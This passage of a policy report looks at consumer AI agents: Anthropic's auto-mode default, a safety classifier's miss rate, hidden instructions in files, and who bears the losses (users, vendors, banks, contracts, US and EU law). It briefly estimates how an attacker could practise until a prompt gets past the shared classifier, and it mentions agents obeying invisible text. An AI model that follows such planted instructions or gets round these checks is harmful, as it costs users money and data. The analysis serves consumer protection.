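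Keeping copies of changed files for longer takes more disk space. If an agent changes 2 gigabytes of files a day, 30 days of copies take up 60 gigabytes, which is a lot on a small laptop. A vendor could keep deleted files longer than edited ones, since a missing original is harder to replace. Either way, consumers need a backup the agent can't reach.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's auto mode is the clearest case of a vendor changing a default for all three groups.

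From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt asking if they wanted to switch. At first, customers on the Enterprise plan and those using Claude through cloud providers had to turn auto mode on themselves. Claude Code's documentation now describes it as the built-in default for terminal sessions in recent versions, whatever the plan.

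Most Claude apps were due to follow in late October on the individual and Team plans. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. These administrators can choose a different default for everyone or switch auto mode off. Their employees therefore have someone who can assess the change in advance, while consumers have to assess it themselves or accept it.

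The argument for the change is that people approve almost every request. Auto mode also adds a check for anyone who had been using bypass mode, which had none. Anthropic has stopped charging individual and Team users for the classifier's extra processing in Claude Code, which removes one reason to turn it off.

Anthropic has a commercial motive too. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

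One objection is that the classifier becomes a shared point of failure. Anthropic uses it in Claude Code, the Claude apps and Duet, so an attack that gets past it in one product may also work in the others. Attackers can buy a subscription and practise. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. If an attacker's attempts succeeded at that rate and independently of each other, the attacker would need about nine tries to find one that worked:

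1,053 ÷ 116 ≈ 9

The attacker could then use the successful version against many people. This is a rough guide, because a real attack would also have to get past the model, and Anthropic might notice the practice runs.

However, restoring manual prompts would offer little protection against this, because the testers approved nearly every command that the classifier missed. A sandbox, a spending cap or a ban on transfers offers much better protection because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

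A stronger objection for consumers is that Anthropic's published data cover Claude Code, a programming tool. Consumers who see a few clear prompts, like those in Yan's study, may review them better than tired programmers do. If so, replacing those prompts would help less.

Auto mode is probably still a reasonable default for consumers, if vendors keep a separate prompt for rare and serious actions such as permanent deletion. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it published the classifier's misses and false alarms on household tasks.

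### Who should answer for the damage?

One view is that people who choose a powerful tool should accept its risks. OpenClaw's trust model is based on this view and lets skilled users do things a cautious company would forbid. Jamieson O'Reilly, who exposed some of OpenClaw's early flaws and now advises the project on security, calls OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment". He told Infosecurity Magazine that he wouldn't give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his own business.

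It is reasonable to hold users responsible for choices they understand. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* warns members of the university, as Anthropic's help page does, that they are responsible for whatever Claude does for them. It is fair to expect them to keep tax records out of a shared folder, as the page advises, but much less fair to blame them for invisible text in a Word file.

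Another view is that vendors should bear the duty, because they choose the defaults and can fix them for everyone. In the earlier example, 500 consumers lost $400 each. A vendor that paid none of that $200,000 would have little financial reason to prevent the losses, apart from its reputation, while one that paid all of it would gain from any fix that cost less than the losses it prevented. However, vendors might remove useful features to avoid claims, and a free project may have no money to pay them.

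Banks and other platforms can provide a third kind of control by restricting every agent that tries to use their services. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that the broker Charles Schwab blocks outside agents from moving clients' money, and that its chief executive sees 10 to 20 such blocks a week for major agents. By late November, several large US banks had restricted payments by outside agents but still allowed read-only access, according to Exame's *Claude Personal Finance* (2026). Anthropic's finance feature is also read-only, according to Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too*.

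A bank's limit protects customers even if they run OpenClaw with no safeguards. But platforms also have commercial interests in restricting agents. Schwab is promoting its own assistant, and Lohrfink points out that banks profit when customers leave cash in low-interest accounts, and that an agent could easily move that cash. A platform should therefore have to explain why security requires a restriction, and allow safer access where it can, as Schwab plans to do for balances and research.

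For now, companies often use their contracts to settle who bears the risk. Finder reviewed the terms of five US trading platforms that offer AI agents and found that all five put the investment risk on the customer. The industry's insurance for failed brokers doesn't cover a bad trade by an agent. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports a warning from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that customers who give outside agents access to their accounts face a "liability transfer".

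Contracts don't override every legal right, and existing law covers part of the problem. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts. But this protection generally excludes transfers made by someone the consumer gave the means of access. It is unclear how a court would treat an agent that had the owner's permission to use an account but was following a stranger's instructions. Congress is still debating liability for agents.

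The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It also covers the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally, which would fit the Davidovs' photographs better than Baude's lecture notes. A victim would still have to prove that the agent was defective, which may be difficult if every agent sometimes follows hidden instructions. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone who loses photographs to OpenClaw might have nobody to claim against.
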